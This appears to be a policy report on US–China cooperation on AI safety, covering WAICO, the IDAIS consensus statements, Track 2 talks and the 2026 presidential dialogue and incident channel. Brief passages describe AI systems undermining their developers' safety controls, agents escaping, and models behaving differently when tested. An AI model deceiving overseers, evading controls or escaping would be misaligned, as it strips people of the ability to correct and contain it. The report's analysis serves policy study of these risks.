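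Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on July 30 and 31: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Another had joined by mid-August, bringing the total to 38. China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and would work to get the organization running, Xinhua reported. In November 2026, WAICO had a founding agreement, members and a headquarters city, but it was not yet fully operating.

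No major Western government has joined WAICO, and none of its first 37 members belongs to the European Union or the G7. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists the members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. India, which hosted the latest AI summit and often speaks for developing countries, is not among them. SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's land and population, although China accounts for a large share of both.

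### What WAICO is for

Under the founding agreement, the organization's Council makes decisions and can set up working groups, and a Secretariat carries out its decisions. Any state may join, and the Council can grant observer status to non-member countries and other intergovernmental organizations. These admission rules are clearer than those of the safety institute network.

SESEC describes three priorities for WAICO. The main one is capacity-building through training, joint research and exchanges on policy and technology. The other two are matching countries that need AI products and skills with those that can supply them, and supporting the UN's work on development and AI governance. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by a communications body of former Soviet states, adds the more technical functions of harmonizing standards, making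 AI systems work together, and supporting open-source software.

Catastrophic risk is not among the three priorities. The agreement commits members to developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and SESEC mentions mitigating risks and promoting trustworthy AI. These aims are similar to those in the Paris summit statement. Neither SESEC nor RCC lists biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control among WAICO's concerns. When Guo described WAICO in November, he spoke of practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South and did not mention safety.

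This could change without a new treaty. The Council could set up a working group on dangerous capabilities, and the work on standards could include methods for testing them. But most members have few specialists who could do this work, and their governments have more immediate reasons to join. Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, along with cooperation centers for Southeast Asia and Africa. If only WAICO's other 37 members received places, and they shared them equally, each would get about 27 a year. That could help a small ministry considerably, but it would not enable a country to evaluate frontier models.

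China also has attractive AI models to offer. Just before the 2026 conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Chatham House says ranked in the top three on one index, at a much lower price than the leading American models. A government that joins WAICO for help using such models will also need to know what to do when someone removes their safeguards. Training in AI safety would therefore fit easily into WAICO's mandate, even though the founders did not make it a priority.

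### A rival bloc or a supplement

Those who see WAICO as a rival bloc stress that it is independent of the UN and that China founded it, hosts it and is by far its strongest member. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) took WAICO as a sign that Beijing wants to lead global standards and infrastructure. Graylin summarized the underlying fear that China could set standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing planned to expand the membership greatly, mostly in the Global South.

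The membership gives this view some support. Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba have long-standing quarrels with the United States and obvious reasons to want an organization without it. But a bloc that required its members to choose sides would have trouble keeping Brazil, Indonesia or Kenya. Kenya is the only one of the 37 named members that also belongs to the safety institute network, and Serbia is a candidate to join the European Union. The published descriptions of the agreement include no requirement that members leave other groups, buy Chinese technology or vote with China.

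The United States may do more than WAICO's rules to make countries choose a side. In August, ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. If Washington sent the letter and the countries complied, WAICO's more independent members would leave, and it would become more like a bloc.

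On the other reading, WAICO supplements groups that did not include most of its members. Thirty-six of the 37 named members are outside the safety institute network, and governments asked for capacity-building more than anything else before the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva. Guterres has proposed a UN fund for AI skills, data and affordable computing power, which WAICO's programs could complement. He called the organization a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The remark was a courtesy to his hosts and did not make WAICO part of the UN.

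Graylin concluded that the rival-bloc reading was right about China's intentions and the other reading was right about WAICO's work. The documents and the membership mostly support him, except on standards. Training courses do not stop a country from following European or American rules, but a shared technical standard might, if it specified different tests or limits. China is the most advanced AI power in the organization, so its companies and institutes would probably write much of any such standard. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO's members will have real influence or just adopt Chinese-led standards. WAICO's first work program should make this clearer.

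The choice between these readings matters less for US–China engagement on catastrophic risk than for trade or influence. American and Chinese companies make the most capable models, but of the two governments, only China's is in WAICO. Even if all WAICO members adopted strict limits on dangerous models, those limits would not bind an American laboratory that offered no services in their countries.

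### Whether the United States takes part

The answers to the four questions differ between the conference and the organization that grew out of it.

| Question | World AI Conference | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Are both governments present? | China hosts; no American government role reported in the safety sessions | Only China |
| In what capacity? | American experts attend as individuals | China is a founding member and host; the United States is absent |
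| Is catastrophic risk on the agenda? | Yes, in some sessions and more generally in Xi's 2026 speech | Not among its stated priorities |
| What can the two sides use? | Contacts, research and proposals for reporting incidents | No safety output so far |

The conference's official outcome documents in 2026 were plans on AI cooperation and development and on ethical governance. The proposal for a common way to report incidents came from a side session, so neither government has to respond to it. It is still useful because American specialists heard what their Chinese counterparts might accept and could report it to officials at home.

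Graylin recommends that Western governments engage with WAICO instead of boycotting it. They could become observers, send specialists to work on evaluation standards, or connect its training programs with the proposed UN fund. He argues that staying away would leave China to shape AI development across much of the Global South. However, a Western presence would lend prestige to an organization that has so far said little about severe risks. An observer would have no vote, but it could propose a working group on those risks, which the Council already has the power to create.

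## Scientist dialogues and jointly written reports

Geoffrey Hinton took part in the fourth International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) while he was in Shanghai for the larger 2025 World AI Conference. At IDAIS, Chinese and Western scientists negotiate and sign joint statements on catastrophic risk. Neither Chinese nor Western governments run it, and Chinese participants co-write the statements, which they cannot do in the safety institute network. But the signatories commit only themselves, so the statements influence governments only if officials use them.

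### The IDAIS meetings

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Russell is at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, is at Tsinghua University. Their statement came out the day before the Bletchley Park summit and appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The other signatories included Max Tegmark and Dawn Song from American universities, and Zeng Yi and BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, from China. The statement asked governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to track AI incidents. It also called for the mandatory, immediate shutdown of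 any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies, and for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The scientists left those red lines undefined until they met in Beijing in March 2024. Hinton joined them there, as did Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zhipu AI's chief executive Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do:

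- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave much to a regulator's judgment, and the signatories admitted that someone would have to turn the lines into tests before a model came close to them. They put the burden of proof on developers and proposed that countries get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any interest in such an audit.

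In Venice that September, the scientists turned to the institutions that would be needed. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for emergency preparedness, safety assurance and research on verification. To prepare for emergencies, each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together to agree on incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires. A developer whose model passed an early-warning threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community the design is safe. The verification research would look for ways a government could check another's claims without seeing its secrets, which might include independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips.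 New signatories included Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, and Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief scientist.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems. Loss of control was no longer a purely future problem, because the scientists could cite experiments in which existing models had undermined their developers' safety controls. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page kept by the research organization FAR.AI, they called for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that countries could verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start. The signatories included Wei Kai of CAICT and Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher who advised xAI.

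The latest dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from April 17 to 19, 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that all four founders signed the statement. It addressed a new subject, the use of AI by terrorists, criminals and lone individuals for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. In the full text, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories predict that groups with minimal capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They ask governments to protect critical infrastructure, to test frontier models for cyber and biological capabilities, and to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders.

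| Meeting | Main subject | Central proposals | Some Chinese signatories | Some Western signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Unacceptable risks in general | Model registration, audits, a third of research budgets for safety | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | Five prohibitions, with proof required from developers | Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zhang Peng | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell |
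| Venice, September 2024 | Institutions | Emergency preparedness, safety cases, verification research | Yao, Xue, Tang Jie | Mary Robinson, Sam Bowman, Bengio |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Verifiable red lines, safe-by-design research | Yao, Fu, Wei Kai | Hinton, Russell, Dan Hendrycks |
| London, April 2026 | Misuse by non-state actors | Protection of infrastructure, testing before release, DNA screening | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Bengio, Russell |

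The statements became narrower and easier for a government to act on. The Ditchley Park and Beijing statements call for a third of research spending to go to safety. The Venice statement weakens this to "a significant fraction", and the London statement drops it. The London statement also omits the international body proposed in Venice, and mostly calls on leading countries to build their own testing capacity and share information about threats. Loss of control was the whole subject of the Shanghai statement, but it appears in the London statement mainly as a risk that cyberattacks should alert governments to.

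The London statement also names the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate, which the first three statements did not. Terrorists with a pathogen threaten both countries, and the two governments can discuss that threat without admitting that their own companies might lose control of a model. But some of the London proposals would be hard on Chinese developers. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delayed release, and to write them into law. They considered this especially important for open-weight models, whose release is irreversible.

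### The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus

IDAIS statements are a few pages long and recommend policies, whereas the International AI Safety Report is a long review of the evidence. The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the report, and Bengio chairs it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reports that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to the advisory panel for the second edition, and that more than 100 experts contributed. The experts had full discretion over the content. A government could therefore comment through its nominee but could not remove a finding, and nominating someone did not commit it to the conclusions.

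The report has been modestly useful in US–China discussions because its list of risks saves two mutually suspicious governments from arguing over whose list to use. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), proposed an agenda for the official dialogue that follows the report's three categories: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. She thought that misuse by non-state actors offered the clearest opening for early cooperation. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggested that a joint technical group compare testing methods and incident reporting for malfunctions. She expected systemic risks, in which she included AI's effects on children and jobs, to be the least politically sensitive.

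The Singapore Consensus addresses the narrower question of what safety researchers should work on. It came out of a 2025 conference in Singapore that brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The first *Singapore Consensus* (2025) had contributors from China's Tsinghua University, as well as from Google DeepMind, the Allen Institute and METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models.

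The first edition of the Singapore Consensus sorted research into three areas. Risk assessment measures what a model can do, what it tends to do and what harm could follow. Development covers specifying what a system is for, building it to do that, and verifying that it does. Control covers monitoring systems after release and ways to intervene when they misbehave. Both the first edition and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treat loss-of-control risk as a separate research topic. The new edition also arranges its priorities by policy area, which should make it easier for officials to use.

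The Singapore Consensus is a list of research questions, so a scientist can sign it without implying that anyone should slow down or accept an inspection. That makes it easier to sign than the IDAIS red lines, and weaker evidence that the two countries' experts agree on policy. It does show that they agree on which research problems are unsolved.

### Seven years of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua

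IDAIS brings together scientists from many countries. In October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS began the longest-running Track 2 talks on AI between American and Chinese experts alone. The idea came up that July at a session on AI governance in Beijing, and people from Brookings then approached Fu Ying, who chaired CISS. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks on the American side, recalled in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the founders worried about an arms race in which each country built up military AI without knowing what the other intended, which might lead to a conflict that neither wanted. He and his colleagues also thought that norms on nuclear weapons had begun between two powers and then spread, and they hoped to repeat this with AI.

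The talks are therefore mainly about AI in war, though the participants identified misuse by terrorists and hackers as a risk early on and have discussed it more in recent years. The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, funds the talks. The delegations met online during the pandemic and otherwise in third countries, including several times in Munich around the annual security conference. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

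Both sides send people from outside academia. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, had been the Pentagon's senior policy official under President Biden. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists two retired senior colonels from China's National Defense University on the Chinese team, along with lawyers, engineers and foreign policy scholars. It adds that a few important members preferred not to be identified.

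Much of the work is on vocabulary. The two sides found early on that without shared definitions they could not be sure they were discussing the same thing, so they set up a working group on terms. CISS proposed 64 terms, Brookings proposed 42, and the group reached a joint interpretation of 25. In Munich in February 2024, the experts discussed the first six, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". A year later, again in Munich, they moved on to AI risks. The two sides proposed 20 terms and then each wrote its own definition of nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

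The result is a pair of parallel glossaries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* appeared in August 2024, and the editors added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. Dong Ting, who worked on it for Tsinghua, told China Daily that the aim was partly to understand "why we define things differently". Because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, an American and a Chinese official could sign the same sentence about AI safety with different dangers in mind.

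A second working group planned to simulate typical military uses of AI, identify what could go wrong, and draft rules and emergency procedures. Members of both delegations have also published together, as in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson), but seven years of meetings have produced little joint writing. Xiao, who attended from the start, said in 2025 that the talks had met their original aim of building understanding among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had limited their progress. Ryan Hass of Brookings gave a similar account in the institution's *From Geneva* (2026), describing rounds with no apparent progress followed by sudden advances.

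### From expert text to official text

Participants in these meetings often suggest that governments have taken up their ideas. An article in China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, says that Track 2 talks laid an important foundation for the official dialogue. Such influence is hard to test, because experts and officials worried about the same danger will often propose the same remedy. Good evidence would be an official's statement of where an idea came from, or a government text that closely copies an expert one. The order in which the texts appeared is weaker evidence, although it can rule out influence when the official text came first.

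The participants' favorite example is human control over nuclear weapons. Kahl said that the Brookings–Tsinghua talks had brought out an agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear launch decisions, and that Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in November 2024. Forrest traced the presidents' agreement to the glossary, which had come out eleven weeks earlier. But he funds the project, and Kahl, who was better placed to know, said only that the endorsement came after the talks. The Pentagon had also promised to keep a human "in the loop" on nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, when Kahl still worked there. The idea was therefore already US policy, and former officials may have brought it to the talks rather than learned it there.

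The talks may have had more effect on the Chinese side, for instance by giving experts who advise Beijing a reason to believe the Americans were sincere. No Chinese official has confirmed this. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Tsinghua team, describes the 2024 statement as an agreement between the two leaders and does not credit the dialogue, although he had good reason to. He suggests that Track 2 experts could now examine whether to extend the statement's principle to other strategic weapons.

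The record on incident notification is longer. The signatories at Ditchley Park wanted governments to track AI incidents, and a year later in Venice they wanted national authorities to report them and plan for emergencies together. The London statement of April 2026 called for arrangements between the leading AI countries to share signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks. On September 3, Xiao proposed that each government name emergency contact points for AI, which might later develop into a proper crisis channel. Less than three weeks later, American and Chinese negotiators proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The two presidents agreed on the incident channel later that month.

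Xiao's proposal is the closest to the official one but the least likely to have caused it, because the negotiators were probably already at work when her article appeared. The Venice proposal had two years to reach officials, but it described something much bigger than a line between two governments. The idea also had other sources. Diplomats knew of direct lines between rivals from the Cold War, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 had given both governments a new reason to want one. The scientists raised the idea early and may have made it seem normal to officials, but the record shows only that their proposals resembled the official one.

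The case that IDAIS affected institutions inside China is much stronger than the nuclear one. CnAISDA's Paris document calls for red lines and early-warning thresholds, and both terms appear in the Venice statement of five months earlier. Yao, Xue and Fu, three of the most prominent people associated with CnAISDA, had signed that statement. The Carnegie Endowment paper on CnAISDA traces the body partly to the inclusion of senior Chinese figures in international forums and publications. Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 framework also uses red lines and early warnings, and two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement. No published draft shows that either document borrowed the terms from Venice.

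The same pattern appears among the companies, but it is weaker. Zhipu AI's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines two months before his company signed the Seoul commitments. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a FAR.AI announcement, reports that Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, met the scientists in Beijing. His company signed the commitments later. The scientists may have persuaded them, but it is just as possible that companies already willing to make promises about safety are the ones that accept such invitations.

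Scientists have reached Chinese officials in person. They presented the statements they drafted in Beijing and Shanghai to senior officials, and the organizers report that those in Beijing were enthusiastic. During the Shanghai dialogue, Hinton and other conference guests also met Chen Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary, according to TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site. These meetings are weak evidence of influence, because officials have reason to be polite to a Nobel laureate anyway and the organizers are not neutral judges of how well a meeting went. China's leaders also hear about these risks from their own advisers. *Special Edition*, a newsletter by Concordia AI, reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that summer's conference that AI able to improve itself could escape human control. If Beijing becomes more worried about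 loss of control, it will be difficult to tell whether IDAIS or Zheng was responsible.

There is no equivalent record of IDAIS scientists presenting a statement to senior American officials. The policymakers who heard the Venice proposals were an international group. Judging by published accounts, the dialogues have had better access to the Chinese government than to the US government.

### Whether unofficial talks are worth having

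Hass has often heard, both in government and since leaving it, that people without official posts cannot achieve much. They cannot make commitments for anyone, and a government that dislikes their conclusions can ignore them. Kyle Chan of Brookings argued in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that the official track matters especially on the Chinese side, because Chinese participants need approval from the top before a subject is really open for discussion.

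R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, accepts that such experts are not the government and sees an advantage in that. They can test an idea that no diplomat could safely raise, and both governments can deny any connection with it if it goes badly. Edelman also said that officials rarely have a hundred hours to spend on a single problem, so they depend on outsiders to do that work. The first official US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, supports his view. Hass called it "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas about what was on the agenda, a kind of misunderstanding that unofficial talks could have exposed beforehand. However, the Brookings–Tsinghua group had already met nine times by then, and this did not prevent the misunderstanding.

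Deniability also makes it hard to prove that the talks are useful. If an official takes an idea from a Track 2 meeting, the arrangement works best when nobody says so. This reasonably explains the lack of evidence, but a supporter could say the same about a useless meeting, so it should not count in the talks' favor.

The dialogues and reports involve many of the same people. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories for Shanghai, 21 of whom had signed at least one earlier statement. Seven people, including two of the organizers, signed all of the first four statements. Bengio helped found IDAIS, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, so agreement among these texts partly reflects his involvement in all three. Newer groups include some of the same people. Two IDAIS signatories,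 Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, chair AIR Net, a research network launched in Beijing in October 2025, and several more are members, according to Beijing Normal University's *Professor Chao Liu Joins the International Research Network*.

The regular participants have argued with each other since 2023, so they can draft a joint statement in three days. Some of them, such as Xue, also advise the Chinese government. The Shanghai meeting added 11 new signatories, including two people from CAICT and a co-founder of the developer StepFun. It is more worrying that the companies most able to cross the red lines have mostly not helped to set them. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, OpenAI or Google DeepMind appears on the signatory lists for the first four meetings.

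Chinese experts also work under a government that restricts public criticism, so an American listener may wonder whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal opinion or an official position. The Tsinghua team has unnamed members, which suggests that some participants see a risk in being identified. Even so, the experts do more than repeat the official line. In her September article, Xiao blamed Washington for sanctions and export controls, as a Chinese official would, but she also wrote that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks and had left the United States to shape it. If a Chinese participant does stay close to the government's view, the Americans at least learn what that view is.

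Secrecy limits what experts on both sides can discuss. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* points out that governments may have good reasons to hide how capable their AI systems are, and that experts could reveal this in conversation. Testing methods are therefore a better subject than test results. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested some topics that would fit: how to evaluate loss-of-control risks, how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, and how to build a test environment that a model can't escape. An American lab and a Chinese lab could discuss all of these without revealing what their best models can do.

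Xiao writes that American and Chinese researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and that some worry that taking part could affect their future travel or cause trouble for their employers. She wants meetings held online or in third countries. Brookings and Tsinghua already hold their talks in third countries, and IDAIS has met in Britain, Italy and China but never in the United States, where American officials and AI companies could most easily attend.

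Americans can still go to China. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip that three policy researchers made to Beijing, shortly before Trump and Xi met there in May 2026, to make what they called the American case on loss of control. They went as private citizens and did not represent the administration. Chinese experts would need an American visa for a comparable trip to Washington, and many would also need their employer's permission to travel.

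## Government talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

Only the US and Chinese governments can commit to warning each other about a dangerous AI system, although experts can suggest it. Before 2026, the two governments had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Presidents Trump and Xi then met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to set up a US–China AI dialogue and an incident channel, a direct line for the governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The governments have published very little about how the dialogue or the channel will work.

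### The Geneva meeting and the nuclear statement

The Geneva talks took place on May 14, 2024, following an understanding that Presidents Biden and Xi had reached in San Francisco six months earlier. The two delegations were badly matched. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Four other bodies supported it, including the science ministry and the internet regulator.

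The United States treated the meeting as a specialist channel for managing AI risks, and its officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China saw the meeting more as a way to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks had once been, and its diplomats objected to American chip controls. China also wanted the United Nations at the center of AI governance, which the United States did not endorse. Both sides called the talks constructive afterwards, but they issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

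Accounts differ on what the meeting covered. MacCarthy and Schonander say it focused on military uses of AI, whereas Geopolitechs, summarizing the official readouts, describes a broader discussion of AI risks and governance. This fits a complaint by Ryan Hass of Brookings that the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander blame mismatched delegations for the talks' drift into politics and trade. Better-matched teams would probably have helped, but Beijing would have had reason to raise chip controls regardless of whom it sent.

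At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety China, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing this statement. The dialogue may have helped, but the principle was already American policy by then.

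MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither president gave anything up in Lima, because each government already had its own reasons to keep humans in charge. The two governments only had to negotiate the timing and setting of the announcement. Neither has much reason to abandon the statement.

The statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons is narrow. It does not explain what human control requires, and it gives neither government a way to check the other. AI could still analyze warnings of an attack or recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to judge an AI-generated warning would still make the decision, but might not have time to question the evidence. According to AI Safety China, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on red lines for its use there.

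### Two years without official talks

After the Geneva talks, both governments said they wanted to continue, but they held no second round. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, many people expected him to revive the dialogue. Geopolitechs describes his administration as lukewarm about it, and the two governments' exchanges about AI were mostly about chip controls.

Some Chinese experts asked publicly for the talks to resume. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did so at Davos in January 2026, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Neither spoke for the government. But just before Trump's visit to Beijing that May, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, described AI safety as a challenge the two countries shared.

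### The Beijing summit and the summer of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. Neither government's readout explicitly mentioned technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. When a reporter asked about AI at the Chinese foreign ministry's regular briefing on May 19, spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. The agreement was an important result of the visit, but the White House had not formally announced it.

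The United States and China agreed to hold talks without saying publicly what they would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. Trump sounded less sure. He told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails and that it was hard to agree on them while competing, but that he wanted some anyway. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at a wider agenda by calling for a "race to the top" on safety.

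Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, by mid-July at the latest. On July 14, MacCarthy and Schonander were still discussing who might attend. They mentioned a rumor that China would send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, and worried that this would make the first meeting too political. A week later, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called them the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

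If that was right, any contact between officials over the summer was preparation for the talks, not a round of them. Neither side had revealed much by September, when Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research organization GovAI, called the available details "scant" in the newsletter ChinaTalk. He hoped the presidents could at least show that their teams had followed up on the May agreement.

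### The New York proposal

Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before the Washington summit. On Sunday, September 20, he told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). He wanted the world's two leading AI powers to be more open with each other about AI, as countries are about other cross-border activities.

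China's account was much vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Bessent and He had discussed AI issues, but it did not mention an alert system. At that point, only the United States had publicly proposed one.

This was probably the September round that Reuters had predicted. When the two governments announced the dialogue a few days later, both referred to a "next" exchange in November, which implies they counted an earlier one. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report reprinted by China Daily, also uses the plural "dialogues" in its headline.

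In Geneva in 2024, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the talks for the United States, and the foreign ministry led for China. In New York, the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier discussed AI and tariffs in the same weekend of talks. Both had the political authority that some officials in Geneva may have lacked, but neither runs an agency that tests AI models. Discussing the two together also made it harder to keep AI safety separate from trade disputes.

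### Whether the Washington summit produced an agreement

Xi was in the United States from September 23 to 25. On the morning of his main meeting with Trump, it was unclear whether the talks would produce a result on AI. Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it as it was (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026). Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and guard together against its misuse.

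The presidents ended the visit without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Within a day, both governments said they had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel.

Timing explains most of the contradiction. The three analysts last updated their commentary at 5:50 p.m. Washington time on Friday, September 25, and the White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at 11:29 that night. China's confirmation came on Saturday, first in a short bulletin, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), and then in a list of eight "deliverables and understandings" from the visit.

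The analysts' wording is still partly justified, because the two governments announced the arrangement in separate statements and neither published a signed agreement or any procedures. It is fair to say that they agreed to create a channel, but the statements don't describe a working hotline.

### The American and Chinese statements compared

The sentences on AI are short. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article reposted by ChinaTechNews, quotes both the U.S. and Chinese versions. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) also contains the Chinese version.

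| Subject | White House, September 25 | China, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Scope | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Testing of models | Not mentioned in the passage on the dialogue | Not mentioned |

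The texts are so similar that officials must have worked on them together. They differ most clearly in what they call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's list does not mention this agreement, and Guo was still speaking of a dialogue on AI two days later. Trump signed an order on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

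Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, but AI researchers generally use it for a system far more capable than any human, which would exclude nearly all the models that might cause an incident soon. American and Chinese negotiators presumably know what Trump means, but an official on duty who receives an alert about an "SI incident" might not. A one-sentence definition in the channel's rules could prevent this confusion.

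The shared scope, "risks and benefits", is broad enough to include almost any subject, including biological weapons and loss of human control, but neither text names these. Neither text mentions non-state actors, whom Bessent had presented as the purpose of the talks in May, or the protection of intellectual property, which Asia Times (2026) had expected to be near the top of the September agenda.

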